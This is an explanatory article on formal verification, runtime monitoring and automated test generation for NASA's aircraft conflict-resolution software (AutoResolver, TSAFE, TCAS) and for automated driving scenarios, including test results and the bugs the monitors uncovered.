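# Formal Verification and Test Generation for Aircraft Separation and Automated Driving

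## What has to be checked, and why is ordinary testing not enough?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. Test generation means using a program to produce the inputs with which engineers test a system. Both matter most for software that can kill people when it makes a mistake and that meets more situations than any team could try, such as programs that keep aircraft apart or drive cars. In both cases, several vehicles move at once, danger depends on timing, and each action of the system under test (the software or vehicle engineers are checking) changes the situation it has to deal with next.

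### Keeping aircraft apart

Air traffic rules set how close two aircraft may come. In most U.S. en-route airspace, controllers must keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) instructions to controllers, lowers this to three miles in some areas with good surveillance, up to flight level 230 (about 23,000 feet). The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the usual vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 and 2,000 feet above it. Either distance is enough by itself, so one airliner may pass directly over another if they meet the vertical minimum. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both minima at the same time. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, and separation assurance means predicting conflicts and changing flight paths in time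 to resolve them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization distinguishes three layers of protection, which Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) described for NASA in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*. Strategic conflict management reduces conflicts in advance through airspace design and traffic planning. Separation provision keeps aircraft in flight at least the minimum distance apart. Collision avoidance acts once separation has failed. People still provide separation, with controllers separating flights under instrument rules and pilots watching for other aircraft. Wing and colleagues found no operating mode that authorises aircraft to separate themselves automatically. Rose (2026), however, reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that the FAA has since begun an $875 million push to use AI in managing the airspace.

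NASA researchers have long worked on the Automated Airspace Concept, a design in which software would take over much of this job. It divides the work among three independent systems according to the time left. The time boundaries below come from Zhao and Rozier (2012), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, and from Erzberger and Heere, in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*.

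| System | Where it runs | Time left, in Zhao and Rozier | Time left, in Erzberger and Heere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResolver | Ground computer | 3 to 20 minutes | About 2 to 30 minutes |
| TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment) | Ground computer | Under 3 minutes; takes control from the controller under 1 minute | Under 2 minutes |
| TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) | Each aircraft | Under 30 seconds | About 20 to 35 seconds |

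AutoResolver and TSAFE measure time to the predicted loss of separation, while TCAS measures it to the predicted collision. Only TCAS is in everyday service; US rules require it on large passenger aircraft. The time boundaries for AutoResolver and TSAFE are parameters of a research design and vary between publications. *Enhancing Automatic Software Testing for Broader Applicability* (Dimjašević, 2018) gives AutoResolver's range as one to eight minutes. NASA's papers call AutoResolver "strategic", but it changes the paths of aircraft already in conflict, which the international scheme calls separation provision.

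Zhao and Rozier say that a single system for everything would be formidably complex and too slow on the hardware of the time. Erzberger and Heere add a geometrical reason for separate systems. An aircraft at speed V and bank angle φ turns on a circle of radius V²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 450 knots and a bank of 25 degrees, the radius is about 6.3 nautical miles, which is more than the separation minimum, and a 30-degree change of heading takes nearly half a minute. AutoResolver starts with an idealised path on which aircraft turn instantly, then corrects it step by step with a more exact trajectory program. When more than two minutes remain, the corrections converge quickly. With less time, the turn takes up most of the manoeuvre, and the idealised path is a poor starting point. TSAFE therefore needs its own simple, self-contained algorithm that includes the turn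 from the start.

### Driving a car

Automated driving software usually has three parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a picture of the road and the objects on it. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. A tester can give the planner a perfect list of objects or feed simulated sensor data to the whole chain, which takes more computation but can reveal that perception missed a pedestrian. Driving has no equivalent of the five-mile rule for aircraft, because the safe gap depends on the situation. A metre can be enough when passing a parked van but is dangerously close when following a lorry on a motorway.

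A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, traffic and speeds, in which its makers intend it to work. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) describes a very narrow domain, a single stretch of road between a few hundred metres and a few kilometres long, in good visibility only. Manufacturers can start with a domain like this and widen it in stages. Any claim that a driving system is safe applies only within its domain, and even there the number of different traffic situations is unlimited.

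### Why test inputs are hard to write

A test input is the complete data that the system under test receives in one run. For AutoResolver, as Dimjašević explains, this is several trajectories, each a sequence of points with three position coordinates and a time. Two aircraft followed for 20 minutes, with a point every ten seconds, already require 960 numbers. The tester cannot choose these numbers freely, because neighbouring points have to fit the speed, climb rate and turning circle of a real aircraft. Otherwise, the test only shows how the software handles impossible flights. The trajectories also have to conflict, or the test will not exercise the code that resolves conflicts, and two plausible flights picked at random will seldom come near each other. Recorded traffic is realistic, but a recording can hold thousands of flights, and engineers who notice odd behaviour in it struggle to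 reduce it to a small case that reproduces the fault.

For a car, the input is a map, the motion of every road user, and a description of the surroundings. Riedmaier and colleagues use a model with five layers: the road, fixed infrastructure such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, movable objects, and the environment, including weather. A test scenario needs values for all five layers, even though it typically lasts only about ten seconds.

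Other people's reactions make testing harder still. If the tested car brakes early, the driver behind it brakes too, and any motion the tester scripted for that driver is now wrong. The same difficulty limits what manufacturers can learn by running new driving software passively in customers' cars, where it receives sensor data but cannot brake or steer. Once the passive software chooses a different action from the one the car took, the recording no longer shows how other drivers would have responded.

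### Testing and proof

Suppose two aircraft fly the same track at the same level, with the follower eight miles behind the leader. A tester can compute the smallest gap for a hundred pairs of speeds, but a proof can cover every pair in which the leader is never slower than the follower, because the gap then can't shrink below eight miles. Controllers already rely on this kind of argument. When they pass aircraft from terminal to en-route control, the FAA lets them start with three miles of separation instead of five if, for instance, the leading aircraft is and will remain faster and the gap keeps growing. The proof depends on the assumption about speeds, so it no longer applies if the follower becomes faster than the leader.

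Riedmaier and colleagues express the distinction in symbols. U is the set of all fully specified scenarios in the operational design domain, M is a model of the vehicle, and ψ (psi) is the safety requirement.

- Testing: check that M satisfies ψ on a finite set of scenarios taken from U.
- Falsification: find one scenario in U on which M violates ψ.
- Verification: prove that M satisfies ψ on every scenario in U.

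A thousand passed tests, or a long search that found no violation, do not rule out a violation elsewhere in U. Verification would, but according to the 2020 survey, formal proof did not yet scale to complex systems. More testing alone is a poor substitute because, by one estimate in the survey, automated cars would have to drive 11 billion miles on American roads to show with confidence that they cause fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. A short official list of tests is also a weak check because manufacturers would tune their cars to pass it.

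### State machines, temporal logic, oracles, monitors and coverage

A finite state machine describes a system as a limited number of states and the events that move it from one state to another. Zhao and Rozier describe TSAFE's alert for a pair of aircraft as a machine with three states: no alert, a predicted loss of separation above the one-minute threshold, and one below it. As time passes, the machine can move from "no alert" to "above" and from "above" to "below". When the pilots carry out a resolution, it returns to "no alert" from either alert state.

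A model checker is a program that checks every reachable state of such a machine. It either confirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. The method's weakness is that the number of states grows rapidly with the number of aircraft. Three aircraft form three pairs, whose alerts can combine in 27 ways, while ten aircraft form 45 pairs, with about 3 × 10²¹ combinations.

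The properties themselves need a precise language. "The aircraft are five miles apart" is true or false at one moment. Temporal logic adds operators that connect moments:

- *Always p*: p holds now and at every later moment.
- *Eventually p*: p holds now or at some later moment.
- *p until q*: q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before that.

The separation rule for cruising aircraft becomes "always (five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically)". A rule for drivers might be "always (if a lane change begins, the indicator is on until the car is in the new lane)". Plain linear temporal logic expresses only the order of events, but timed versions add time limits, as in "always (if there is an alert, then eventually, within 60 seconds, there is no alert)". Without the limit, an alert that lasted an hour would satisfy the formula.

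A test oracle is the rule or program that decides whether the outcome of a test is acceptable. An oracle for a program that sorts a list is easy to write because it can check that the list is in order. One for separation software is harder to write because a conflict usually has many acceptable solutions and no reference answer. AutoResolver's developers used to examine the outcome of every test by hand. One requirement that Dimjašević drew up with them, that the software should find a resolution for every conflict, could serve as part of an oracle.

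A monitor is a program that follows a run and reports whether a stated property held. For the alert rule with its 60-second bound, the verdict is "false" if an alert stands for 61 seconds. If the recording stops 20 seconds after an alert began, the property is neither satisfied nor broken. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors with a third verdict, "unknown", for such cases. Checking one finished run often takes much less computation than finding a run that satisfies a formula.

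Coverage is the share of a defined set of items that the tests have exercised, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what the set is. In a single test of TSAFE, a conflict might appear, the time remaining might fall below the one-minute threshold, and the pilots might then turn and end the conflict. This test visits all three states of the alert machine, so state coverage is 100%. It makes three of the four moves between states described above, so transition coverage is 75%. The missing move is the one where a conflict is resolved with more than a minute remaining. Neither figure depends on the angle at which the aircraft met or how fast they flew.

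### Three levels of scenario description

Engineers who test driving systems organise their inputs as scenarios. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario describes how such scenes develop over time. Scenarios have three levels, which differ in how much of that development the engineer fixes in advance. For years people used the names of these levels loosely. In 2025, Neurohr and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center revised the definitions and stated them mathematically. A lane change can illustrate all three levels. Car A is the car being tested, and car B moves in front of it from the lane to its left.

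An abstract scenario specifies only relations, written in temporal logic, such as "B is in the left lane and ahead of A, until B is in A's lane and ahead of A". A world model accompanies the formula and describes how the vehicles can behave. The abstract scenario represents every course of events that fits both the formula and the world model.

A logical scenario replaces the relations with parameters and their ranges. Formally, it is a function that assigns a concrete scenario to each choice of values. For example, car A might drive at 80 to 120 km/h, while car B starts 10 to 60 metres ahead, drives 0 to 30 km/h slower and takes 3 to 6 seconds to change lanes. With steps of 5 km/h, 5 metres and one second, these ranges give 2,772 combinations. A second merging car, with its own gap, speed and duration, raises the number to 853,776.

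A concrete scenario fixes every value. For example, A travels at 100 km/h, B is 25 metres ahead at 85 km/h, and the manoeuvre takes four seconds. The 2025 revision clears up an old ambiguity by distinguishing what is set before a run from what is recorded afterwards. Before the run, an engineer can fix only the starting scene and the settings of the other vehicles, because A's own response is being tested. The run then produces a complete record, a function C: T → S that assigns a scene in S to each moment in T. Two versions of A's software can start from identical values and produce different records, one with gentle braking and one with a crash.

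A program can generate thousands of test inputs from a logical scenario in seconds by picking values from its ranges. Generating them from an abstract scenario requires a constraint solver, and for some logics no algorithm can do this in every case. But the abstract form is far more compact. If B may either brake or hold its speed at each of 20 successive seconds, there are 1,048,576 possible courses. One short formula allows them all, whereas the logical scenario needs a separate parameter for each of the 20 choices.

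Abstract scenarios, however, are easier to check against recorded drives, because a monitor can evaluate the scenario's formula on the recording. To decide whether a recording belongs to a logical scenario, someone has to find parameter values, and often driver models, that reproduce it exactly.

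## How are realistic aircraft conflicts generated as test inputs?

*Test-Case Generation for Runtime Analysis and Vice-Versa* (Dimjašević and Giannakopoulou, 2015) puts AutoResolver at about 65,000 lines of Java. For each conflict, AutoResolver tries many manoeuvres, such as a turn or a temporary change of altitude, and picks the one that resolves the conflict with the least expected delay to the flights. To evaluate a manoeuvre, it gets the aircraft's resulting path from ACES, a simulator whose core alone has about 450,000 lines.

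AutoResolver's developers usually tested the two programs together on recorded traffic. A test involved 4,800 or 10,000 aircraft and ran for three to seven hours. They could not choose which conflicts the traffic contained, so to see how AutoResolver handled two aircraft meeting at 20 degrees while one climbed, they needed a recording that happened to contain such a pair.

Giannakopoulou, Howar and colleagues (2014), in *Taming test inputs for separation assurance*, added a much lighter way to test AutoResolver. They wrote a wrapper program around it that turns a few parameters into complete trajectories that conflict.

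### Building a conflict backwards

The wrapper works in five steps.

1. It replaces the simulator with stubs, small stand-in programs that create and modify trajectories. They are less exact than ACES but much faster.
2. The tester picks a type of encounter from a list that AutoResolver's developers suggested. In a cruise scenario, both aircraft fly level. In a climb scenario, each climbs or descends for part of its path, and they may lose separation before, during or after that part. A turn scenario is a cruise scenario in which one or both aircraft change heading.
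3. The tester sets the parameters, such as airspeed, heading, climb rate and the time until the aircraft meet.
4. The wrapper chooses a meeting point in space, reverses both headings and flies the aircraft backwards from that point for the chosen time. This gives their starting positions.
5. The stub generates both trajectories forwards from these positions, and the wrapper passes them to AutoResolver.

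Suppose a tester wants two aircraft to meet in six minutes, both cruising at 500 knots on the same level, one heading east and the other north. The wrapper calculates every coordinate from the speed, headings and time the tester supplies. Each aircraft covers 50 nautical miles in six minutes, so the first starts 50 miles west of the meeting point and the second 50 miles south of it, about 71 miles apart.

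The aircraft lose separation before they reach the meeting point. If both fly at speed v and their headings differ by an angle θ, then at time τ before the meeting each is a distance vτ from the meeting point. The two aircraft and the meeting point form an isosceles triangle whose base, the distance between the aircraft, is 2vτ·sin(θ/2). The closing speed is therefore 2v·sin(θ/2).

| Angle between headings | Closing speed at 500 knots each | Time before the meeting point at which the gap reaches 5 miles |
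|---|---|---|
| 20° | 174 knots | 104 seconds |
| 90° | 707 knots | 25 seconds |
| 180° (head-on) | 1,000 knots | 18 seconds |

These differences can determine whether a test reaches AutoResolver's main code. The version that Dimjašević and Giannakopoulou tested handled only conflicts one to eight minutes away. If the aircraft are to meet in 150 seconds, a pair at right angles loses separation after about 125 seconds, which is within that range. A pair at 20 degrees loses it after 46 seconds, so AutoResolver leaves the conflict to other systems. If the aircraft are to meet in 100 seconds, the 20-degree pair is already too close when the test begins. At an angle of zero and equal speeds, the closing speed is zero, so flying the two aircraft backward from the meeting point never separates them.

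When one aircraft is climbing, the timing also depends on the vertical minimum. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute through another's level comes within 1,000 feet of it vertically 40 seconds before the meeting point. In the 20-degree encounter, the pair is already inside five miles by then, so the loss of separation begins 40 seconds before the meeting point instead of 104. At right angles, the aircraft come within 1,000 feet vertically before they come within five miles horizontally, so the loss still begins at 25 seconds.

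Building conflicts backwards produces plausible flights, but not the mix of encounters found in real traffic. If a tester tries angles from 20 to 180 degrees in equal steps, head-on encounters count as much as any other, however rare they are in practice. The share of these tests that AutoResolver fails therefore does not estimate how often it would fail in service. Benchmarks for conflict-resolution algorithms have a similar problem. Pelegrín and Cerulli (2024), in *Aircraft conflict resolution*, criticise the standard ones because they either send every flight towards one common point or place flights completely at random. Their own generator lets the user adjust how hard the conflicts are to resolve.

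### Several conflicts in one test

The 2014 wrapper produced one conflict at a time. Some requirements apply only when there are several conflicts, such as the rule that AutoResolver should deal with the most urgent one first. Dimjašević and Giannakopoulou therefore extended the wrapper to any number of aircraft and conflicts.

The program takes the values for each parameter from a range with a fixed step. In one example, the time to loss of separation runs from 400 to 540 seconds in steps of 20 (eight values), the angle between the headings runs from 20 to 180 degrees in steps of 20 (nine values), and the airspeed is 450, 500 or 550 knots. One conflict therefore has 8 × 9 × 3 = 216 possible settings. Testing every combination of five conflicts would take 216⁵, or about 4.7 × 10¹¹, tests. At the average of 2.08 seconds per test, running them one after another would take about 31,000 years.

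The two researchers avoided this product by placing the five meeting points so far apart that aircraft in one conflict could not get in the way of those in another. The settings of one conflict should then have no effect on how AutoResolver handles another, so the tests don't need to cover every combination of settings across conflicts. Each test uses one setting for each conflict, and in the example, 216 tests are enough to take every conflict through all of its own settings. The program also staggers the five lists of settings so that no two conflicts in a test have the same time to loss of separation.

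These tests leave out some of the hardest situations, in which an aircraft avoiding one conflict enters the path of aircraft from another. For this reason, AutoResolver's developers later asked for tests with the meeting points closer together.

The extended wrapper deliberately creates one kind of interference, the secondary conflict, in which an aircraft changes course to avoid a second aircraft and its new path conflicts with a third. Testers cannot place the third aircraft in advance because they do not know which manoeuvre AutoResolver will select. The wrapper therefore runs AutoResolver on the first two aircraft and records the new path. It then picks a point on that path, works backwards from it to generate the third aircraft's flight, and builds a new test with all three. For example, to create a secondary conflict after three minutes, it picks the point that the diverted aircraft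 will reach after three minutes and gives the third aircraft a three-minute flight to that point.

Before accepting the new test, a monitor checks that the third aircraft does not conflict with either original path before the first two aircraft conflict with each other. Otherwise AutoResolver would resolve that conflict first and might never produce the manoeuvre the test depends on. Even if the test passes this check, the secondary conflict may not occur, because AutoResolver checks each possible manoeuvre against all the aircraft in the sector and may choose a different one once the third aircraft is there.

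Each test in the main experiment had five pairs of aircraft and one extra aircraft meant to cause a secondary conflict. The program generated 3.5 million of these tests. It ran each one nine times, once from the original starting positions and eight times after letting all the aircraft fly on for one to eight minutes, for a total of 31.5 million runs. With 30 batches running in parallel, the work took about three days instead of 84.

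### Covering combinations without the full grid

The wrapper defines the form of a test, but testers still have to choose which values to try. NASA researchers had already studied this choice on TSAFE, which takes much simpler input than AutoResolver. In *Formal testing for separation assurance*, Giannakopoulou, Bushnell and colleagues (2011) compared the strengths and weaknesses of three ways of generating tests for a prototype. They drew on earlier research into pairwise testing and symbolic execution, both of which avoid testing a full grid of values.

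Combinatorial testing assumes that most faults depend on only a few inputs at once. Testers choose a strength t and build a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters occurs at least once. Pairwise testing is the simplest form, with t = 2. For the single conflict with 216 settings, 72 tests are enough to cover all pairs, because the two longest lists have eight and nine values. The reduction is far greater with many parameters, since the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Five conflicts have 15 parameters in total. A pairwise array for these needs at least 81 tests, one for each pair of angles in two different conflicts, whereas the full grid needs 470 billion.

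In *Algorithmic Input Generation for More Effective Software Testing* (2022), Epifanovskaya, Meeson and colleagues measured how well such arrays find faults in a small module based on TCAS. The module has 12 inputs, and the team gave each between two and ten representative values, for 460,800 combinations in all. They made 28 faulty copies of the program, each with one small error, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and counted how many of the errors each set of tests revealed. For comparison, they ran random sets of the same sizes. They also tried a combined method, in which a covering array selects ranges of values and a random generator picks a number within each range.

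| Strength t | Tests in array and in random set | Errors found by array | Errors found by random set | Tests in combined method | Errors found by combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 4 | 37 | 1 |
| 3 | 400 | 16 | 19 | 144 | 13 |
| 4 | 1,215 | 21 | 23 | 476 | 21.7 (average of three arrays) |
| 5 | 3,607 | 27 | 26 | 1,334 | 23 (average of three arrays) |
| 6 | 11,018 | 27 | 26 | 3,837 | 28 |

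Epifanovskaya and colleagues concluded that the number of tests explains most of the improvement from top to bottom. The structure of the array helped with one error that showed up only for a single combination of six input values, because a six-way array always contains that combination. If those six inputs are the ones with the most values, a random test has a 1 in 7,200 chance (10 × 10 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 7,200) of containing it, and the chance that about 11,000 random tests all miss it is (1 − 1/7200)¹¹⁰¹⁶, or about 22%.

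The arrays still missed one error. The correct program compares the current vertical separation with a limit of 600 feet, while the faulty copy used 500. The array's only values for this input were 299, 300 and 601, and both programs treat all three the same way. The array had covered every combination of six inputs, but only for the values the testers had chosen. The combined method caught this error because it could pick a number between 500 and 600.

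The small differences in the table are weak evidence. When the team changed only the order in which they listed the ranges, three four-way arrays from the combined method found 23, 17 and 25 errors. That spread of eight errors is much larger than the difference of one or two between the plain arrays and the random sets at the higher strengths.

Covering arrays can also consist mostly of uneventful situations. Of the 100 inputs in the pairwise array, 95 led to no advice to the pilot, five to advice to climb, and none to advice to descend. The team then built test sets by starting from inputs that did produce advice to descend and changing three values at a time. Each set had 2,988 tests and found 27 of the 28 errors, as many as the six-way array found with almost four times as many tests. The NASA wrapper also focuses on eventful situations by making sure that the aircraft in a test are on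 course to lose separation.

### Deriving inputs from the code

Symbolic execution chooses test inputs by analyzing the conditions in the program. Consider a routine that ignores conflicts less than 60 seconds away. For other conflicts, it turns one aircraft if the angle between the headings is below 30 degrees and otherwise makes one aircraft climb. A dynamic symbolic execution tool first runs this routine with, for example, a time of 0 and an angle of 0, and records that the time being less than 60 decided the path. It then reverses that condition and uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, to find a time of at least 60. The next run reaches the test on the angle, and the tool reverses that condition too, so three runs cover all three paths.

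Real separation software is harder to treat this way because its conditions contain sines, cosines and distances on a sphere, and solvers often cannot tell whether such conditions have a solution. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and NASA Ames have developed the tool JDart since 2010, with AutoResolver as its main test. JDart can replace a trigonometric function with an approximation or pass the condition to a specialised solver. It checks that any proposed solution satisfies the original condition in Java arithmetic before using it.

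JDart's developers compared it with random testing on a single AutoResolver conflict in which only the difference between the two headings could vary. JDart needed three tests, which ran in less than a second. Random testing ran 1,969 tests in 80 seconds, and its branch coverage, the share of decision outcomes in the code that the tests reach, was one percentage point higher. Coverage was low for both methods because large parts of AutoResolver cannot run when there is only one conflict.

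On a wheel-brake controller with 18 inputs, 190,715 random tests covered only five different paths. On a collision-avoidance module with 12 inputs, JDart explored every possible path but covered only 93% of the branches, because the remaining 7% was dead code that no input could reach from the starting point of the test.

Even so, three tests cannot cover the range of possible encounter geometries. Two headings may follow the same path through the code, although the aircraft lose separation 25 seconds before the meeting point with one heading and 104 seconds before it with the other. An error in the size of a turn might matter in only one of these cases. Giannakopoulou and colleagues therefore compared their test sets by code coverage and also by which resolutions AutoResolver attempted and which succeeded. The second measure can show, for instance, that a test set never led to a successful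 change of altitude, although the code for altitude changes had run.

### Deriving inputs from the rules

Tests derived only from the code also miss any rule the programmers forgot, because the code has no branch for symbolic execution to reach. Tests derived from a written specification can cover such rules. In *Automatically Generated Test Frames from an S Specification of Separation Minima*, Donat (1998) started from the separation rules for aircraft over the North Atlantic, which other researchers had already written in formal logic. The required distance depends on factors such as aircraft type, region and route. In three hours, Donat's program turned the rules into 169 test frames, of which 125 describe aircraft that are separated and 44 describe aircraft that are not.

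A test frame lists conditions, and an engineer then has to find specific positions and times that satisfy them. For example, one frame describes two jets on routes more than 90 degrees apart. Both have reported passing a common point, and it has been more than ten minutes since a time calculated from their routes. The frame also supplies the expected result, in this case "separated", which a grid of trajectories does not.

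Donat's tests cover every condition in the rules, but not every combination of conditions. Suppose a rule applies if A or B is true and C or D is also true. The four conditions can be true or false in 16 ways, but two tests count as full coverage, one with A and C true and the other with B and D true. A program that wrongly rejected the combination of A and D could pass both.

More recently, developers have used program analysis to help write tests for ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* (2019) presents FastPACE, a tool that calculates weakest preconditions, the least restrictive conditions on the inputs that guarantee a chosen result. If a program subtracts 120 seconds from the time remaining and the tester wants more than 60 seconds left afterwards, the weakest precondition is that more than 180 seconds remain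 at the start. The tests are meant to help show that an implementation of ACAS X matches its specification.

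## How can millions of test outcomes be judged?

AutoResolver's developers could check the output of a few long tests by hand, but not that of 31.5 million runs. A program can do the checking only if someone first defines a correct outcome. Defining one is difficult for AutoResolver because it solves an optimisation problem.

Suppose AutoResolver tries six manoeuvres for a conflict. Three of them resolve it, with delays of 15, 40 and 90 seconds, and AutoResolver picks the 15-second one. A tester can confirm that 15 seconds is the shortest of these delays, but not that it is the shortest possible, because a turn that AutoResolver never tried might have caused a delay of only 10 seconds. Dimjašević explains that such a system compares candidate solutions with one another, while the true optimum remains unknown. Choosing the least delay for each conflict doesn't guarantee the least delay overall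 either, because AutoResolver deals with conflicts one at a time, and the manoeuvre with the least delay in one conflict may block the solution with the least delay in the next.

Metamorphic testing can be used without a reference answer. It checks how outputs change when the inputs change in a known way. For instance, rotating a whole encounter by 90 degrees in a simulation without wind should also rotate the resolution by 90 degrees. Researchers on the NASA project instead looked for rules that every acceptable outcome should satisfy.

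### Four properties and an information monitor

Dimjašević and Giannakopoulou worked out four properties in several rounds of discussion with AutoResolver's developers:

- **P1:** Every conflict gets a resolution.
- **P2:** AutoResolver resolves the initial conflicts, meaning those it detects before it starts resolving any, in order of their time to loss of separation, with the most urgent first.
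- **P3:** If a resolution creates a new conflict, AutoResolver inserts it into its list of conflicts according to its time to loss of separation.
- **P4:** The resolution that AutoResolver picks never causes a secondary conflict more imminent than the conflict it resolves.

Under P4, a manoeuvre that resolves a conflict 300 seconds away may lead to another one 400 seconds away, but not to one 120 seconds away.

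The two researchers also defined an information monitor, M1, which gives no pass or fail verdict. For each conflict, it records the type of resolution AutoResolver picks, such as a turn or a temporary change of altitude, and how that type changes if AutoResolver runs later. The developers wanted this information because air traffic controllers value stable advice.

None of the four properties concerns delay. A faulty version of AutoResolver that always picked the slowest successful manoeuvre could satisfy all of them, so the properties test the logic around the optimisation but not the quality of the chosen solution.

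### Monitoring without changing the source code

To check these properties, a monitor needs information from inside the program, such as the order in which AutoResolver takes up conflicts. Engineers usually get this by adding commands to the source code, but that would have interfered with the developers' ongoing work on it. So Dimjašević and Giannakopoulou instead used AspectJ, an extension of Java that keeps the monitoring code in separate units called aspects.

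An aspect has two main parts, a pointcut and advice. The pointcut specifies moments in a run, such as every call to a particular method, and the advice is code that runs before or after them. Java programs normally compile to bytecode, an intermediate language that the Java Virtual Machine executes. AspectJ's compiler weaves the advice into AutoResolver's bytecode at the places the pointcuts specify, without changing the source code.

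An aspect for P2, for example, could use a pointcut that matches each call to the method that resolves a conflict. Its advice would compare the conflict's time to loss of separation with the previous conflict's, and log the test if the new time was shorter. The developers then need to examine only the logged tests. The researchers wrote one aspect for each property and one for M1, and a configuration file switches each on or off.

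The aspect for M1 also creates the eight delayed runs of every test. After each call that starts conflict detection and resolution, its advice flies the aircraft forward and repeats the call. The pointcut excludes calls that the advice itself makes, because otherwise each repeat would trigger more repeats endlessly. The monitors for P1 to P4 stay active in all nine runs.

Pointcuts of this kind find a method by its name, so if the developers rename it, the monitor no longer matches any calls and reports no violations.

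### Making the properties matter

P3 and P4 apply only when a resolution causes a secondary conflict, so the wrapper places a third aircraft on the path that AutoResolver chose.

The time at which the third aircraft reaches the path determines which property is tested. Suppose the original conflict is 300 seconds away. If the third aircraft arrives after 120 seconds, the scenario tests P4, because AutoResolver should now reject the manoeuvre it chose before. If the aircraft arrives after 400 seconds, the scenario tests P3, because AutoResolver may keep the manoeuvre and would then have a new conflict to add to its list.

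Dimjašević compares AutoResolver's role in building these tests to that of a constraint solver. AutoResolver's developers had written their own test generators, but told the researchers they had never seen secondary conflicts produced this way.

### What the monitors found

The monitors reported no violations of P2, but AutoResolver did violate P1. Some of the conflicts it left unresolved were too close in time, some were too far ahead, and others involved aircraft that had already lost separation. The test design partly explains these failures. A conflict that starts 430 seconds away is only 10 seconds away after a delay of 420 seconds, and after a delay of 480 seconds the aircraft have already lost separation. AutoResolver therefore violates P1 in two of that conflict's nine runs.

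In the remaining failures, AutoResolver reported that neither plane could manoeuvre or "be unfrozen", a message the researchers could not interpret. The developers explained that it appears when the aircraft have already received a resolution in the same round, and the logs confirmed this. The earlier tests could not have shown this behaviour because each had only one conflict.

AutoResolver was working as its developers intended in all these cases, so P1 was too broad. Dimjašević suggests shortening the monitor's time window or filtering the logs afterwards. Any exemption has to be narrow, because a filter that removed every conflict between "frozen" aircraft would also hide a conflict that AutoResolver failed to resolve in later rounds.

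The tests could not reveal that kind of failure. M1 moves the aircraft along their original paths and never applies the resolutions, so no test follows an aircraft through several rounds of advice. As a next step, Dimjašević proposes properties that compare consecutive rounds. These could detect reversals, in which the system advises an aircraft to climb and later to descend. Other researchers described this problem in an analysis of ACAS X.

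P4 also seemed to fail at first. In one case, AutoResolver resolved a conflict 75 seconds away with a manoeuvre that brought the aircraft into conflict with a third one after 0.0 seconds. In every reported violation of P4, the new conflict began at 0.0 seconds. The researchers checked their monitor, found no error, and gave the developers the detailed trajectories from one test. A developer noticed that the original path and the resolution path started at different points.

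A bug in the stub that replaces the simulator caused the violations. When the stub created a path, it left out the starting point and began with the first point the aircraft would fly to, five seconds later. At 500 knots, an aircraft covers about 0.7 nautical miles in that time. The offset makes little difference to an original flight, but a resolution path has to start where the aircraft is. Once the researchers corrected the stub, the violations disappeared.

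Earlier testing with hundreds of thousands of generated tests had not exposed this bug. The bug also revealed a weakness in AutoResolver, whose logic assumes that both paths start at the same point. When that assumption was false, AutoResolver picked a manoeuvre that led straight into another conflict. Dimjašević asks why the developers should not make the logic robust to a trajectory generator that breaks the assumption.

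### Vacuous satisfaction and property coverage

The monitors found no violation of P3 in any of the 31.5 million runs, but AutoResolver never inserted a new conflict, so the runs did not test whether it does so correctly.

P3 has the form "if AutoResolver inserts a new conflict, it puts it in the right place". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a run with no insertions satisfies the property vacuously. A test with two aircraft on opposite sides of the country would satisfy all four properties in the same way.

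The researchers discovered the problem because they had also written monitors to check whether the tests exercised the properties. For P3, they counted calls to the method that adds secondary conflicts to the list, and found that the tests did not exercise it. The tests were not at fault, because the researchers checked and found that some resolutions did cause a later conflict within AutoResolver's time range, as P3 requires. The developers then explained that when this version of AutoResolver handles ordinary en-route conflicts, it does not add secondary conflicts to its list but leaves them for its next run to detect. Only conflicts with bad weather might use the insertion code, and the wrapper could not yet generate those.

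Whether AutoResolver satisfies P3 therefore depends on how P3 is formalised. The monitor checked that every inserted conflict was in the right place, which was vacuously true. Under a stricter reading, AutoResolver must insert every new conflict within its time range, and the runs with secondary conflicts violated this requirement. The developers' explanation suggests that this behaviour is deliberate, but a tester who saw only "no violations" would not have known about it.

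Dimjašević uses "property coverage" to mean a measure of whether tests exercise the logic of each property. P4 has three branches: the chosen resolution causes no secondary conflict, a less imminent one, or a more imminent one. He would like tests to cover all three, but a run that reaches the last branch violates P4, so tests of correct software can never do so. A tester can instead offer AutoResolver a manoeuvre that would cause a more imminent conflict and confirm that it chooses a different manoeuvre.

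Code coverage could also reveal that the insertion method never ran, but only as one of many items the tests did not reach. Property coverage connects the gap to a particular claim about the software. But it would count P3 as exercised after a few correct insertions, although the software might still make mistakes with longer lists or when two conflicts have almost the same time.

### A conflict that disappeared

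M1 produced about 20 gigabytes of records. The table shows two conflicts from the 2015 presentation of the study. AutoResolver identifies each type of resolution by a number.

| Delay before AutoResolver runs | Conflict A: time to loss of separation | Conflict A: resolution type | Conflict B: time to loss of separation | Conflict B: resolution type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 430 s | 26 | 445 s | 3 |
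| 60 s | 370 s | 26 | No conflict | – |
| 120 s | 310 s | 26 | No conflict | – |
| 180 s | 250 s | 26 | 265 s | 3 |
| 240 s | 190 s | 26 | 205 s | 3 |
| 300 s | 130 s | 13 | 145 s | 3 |
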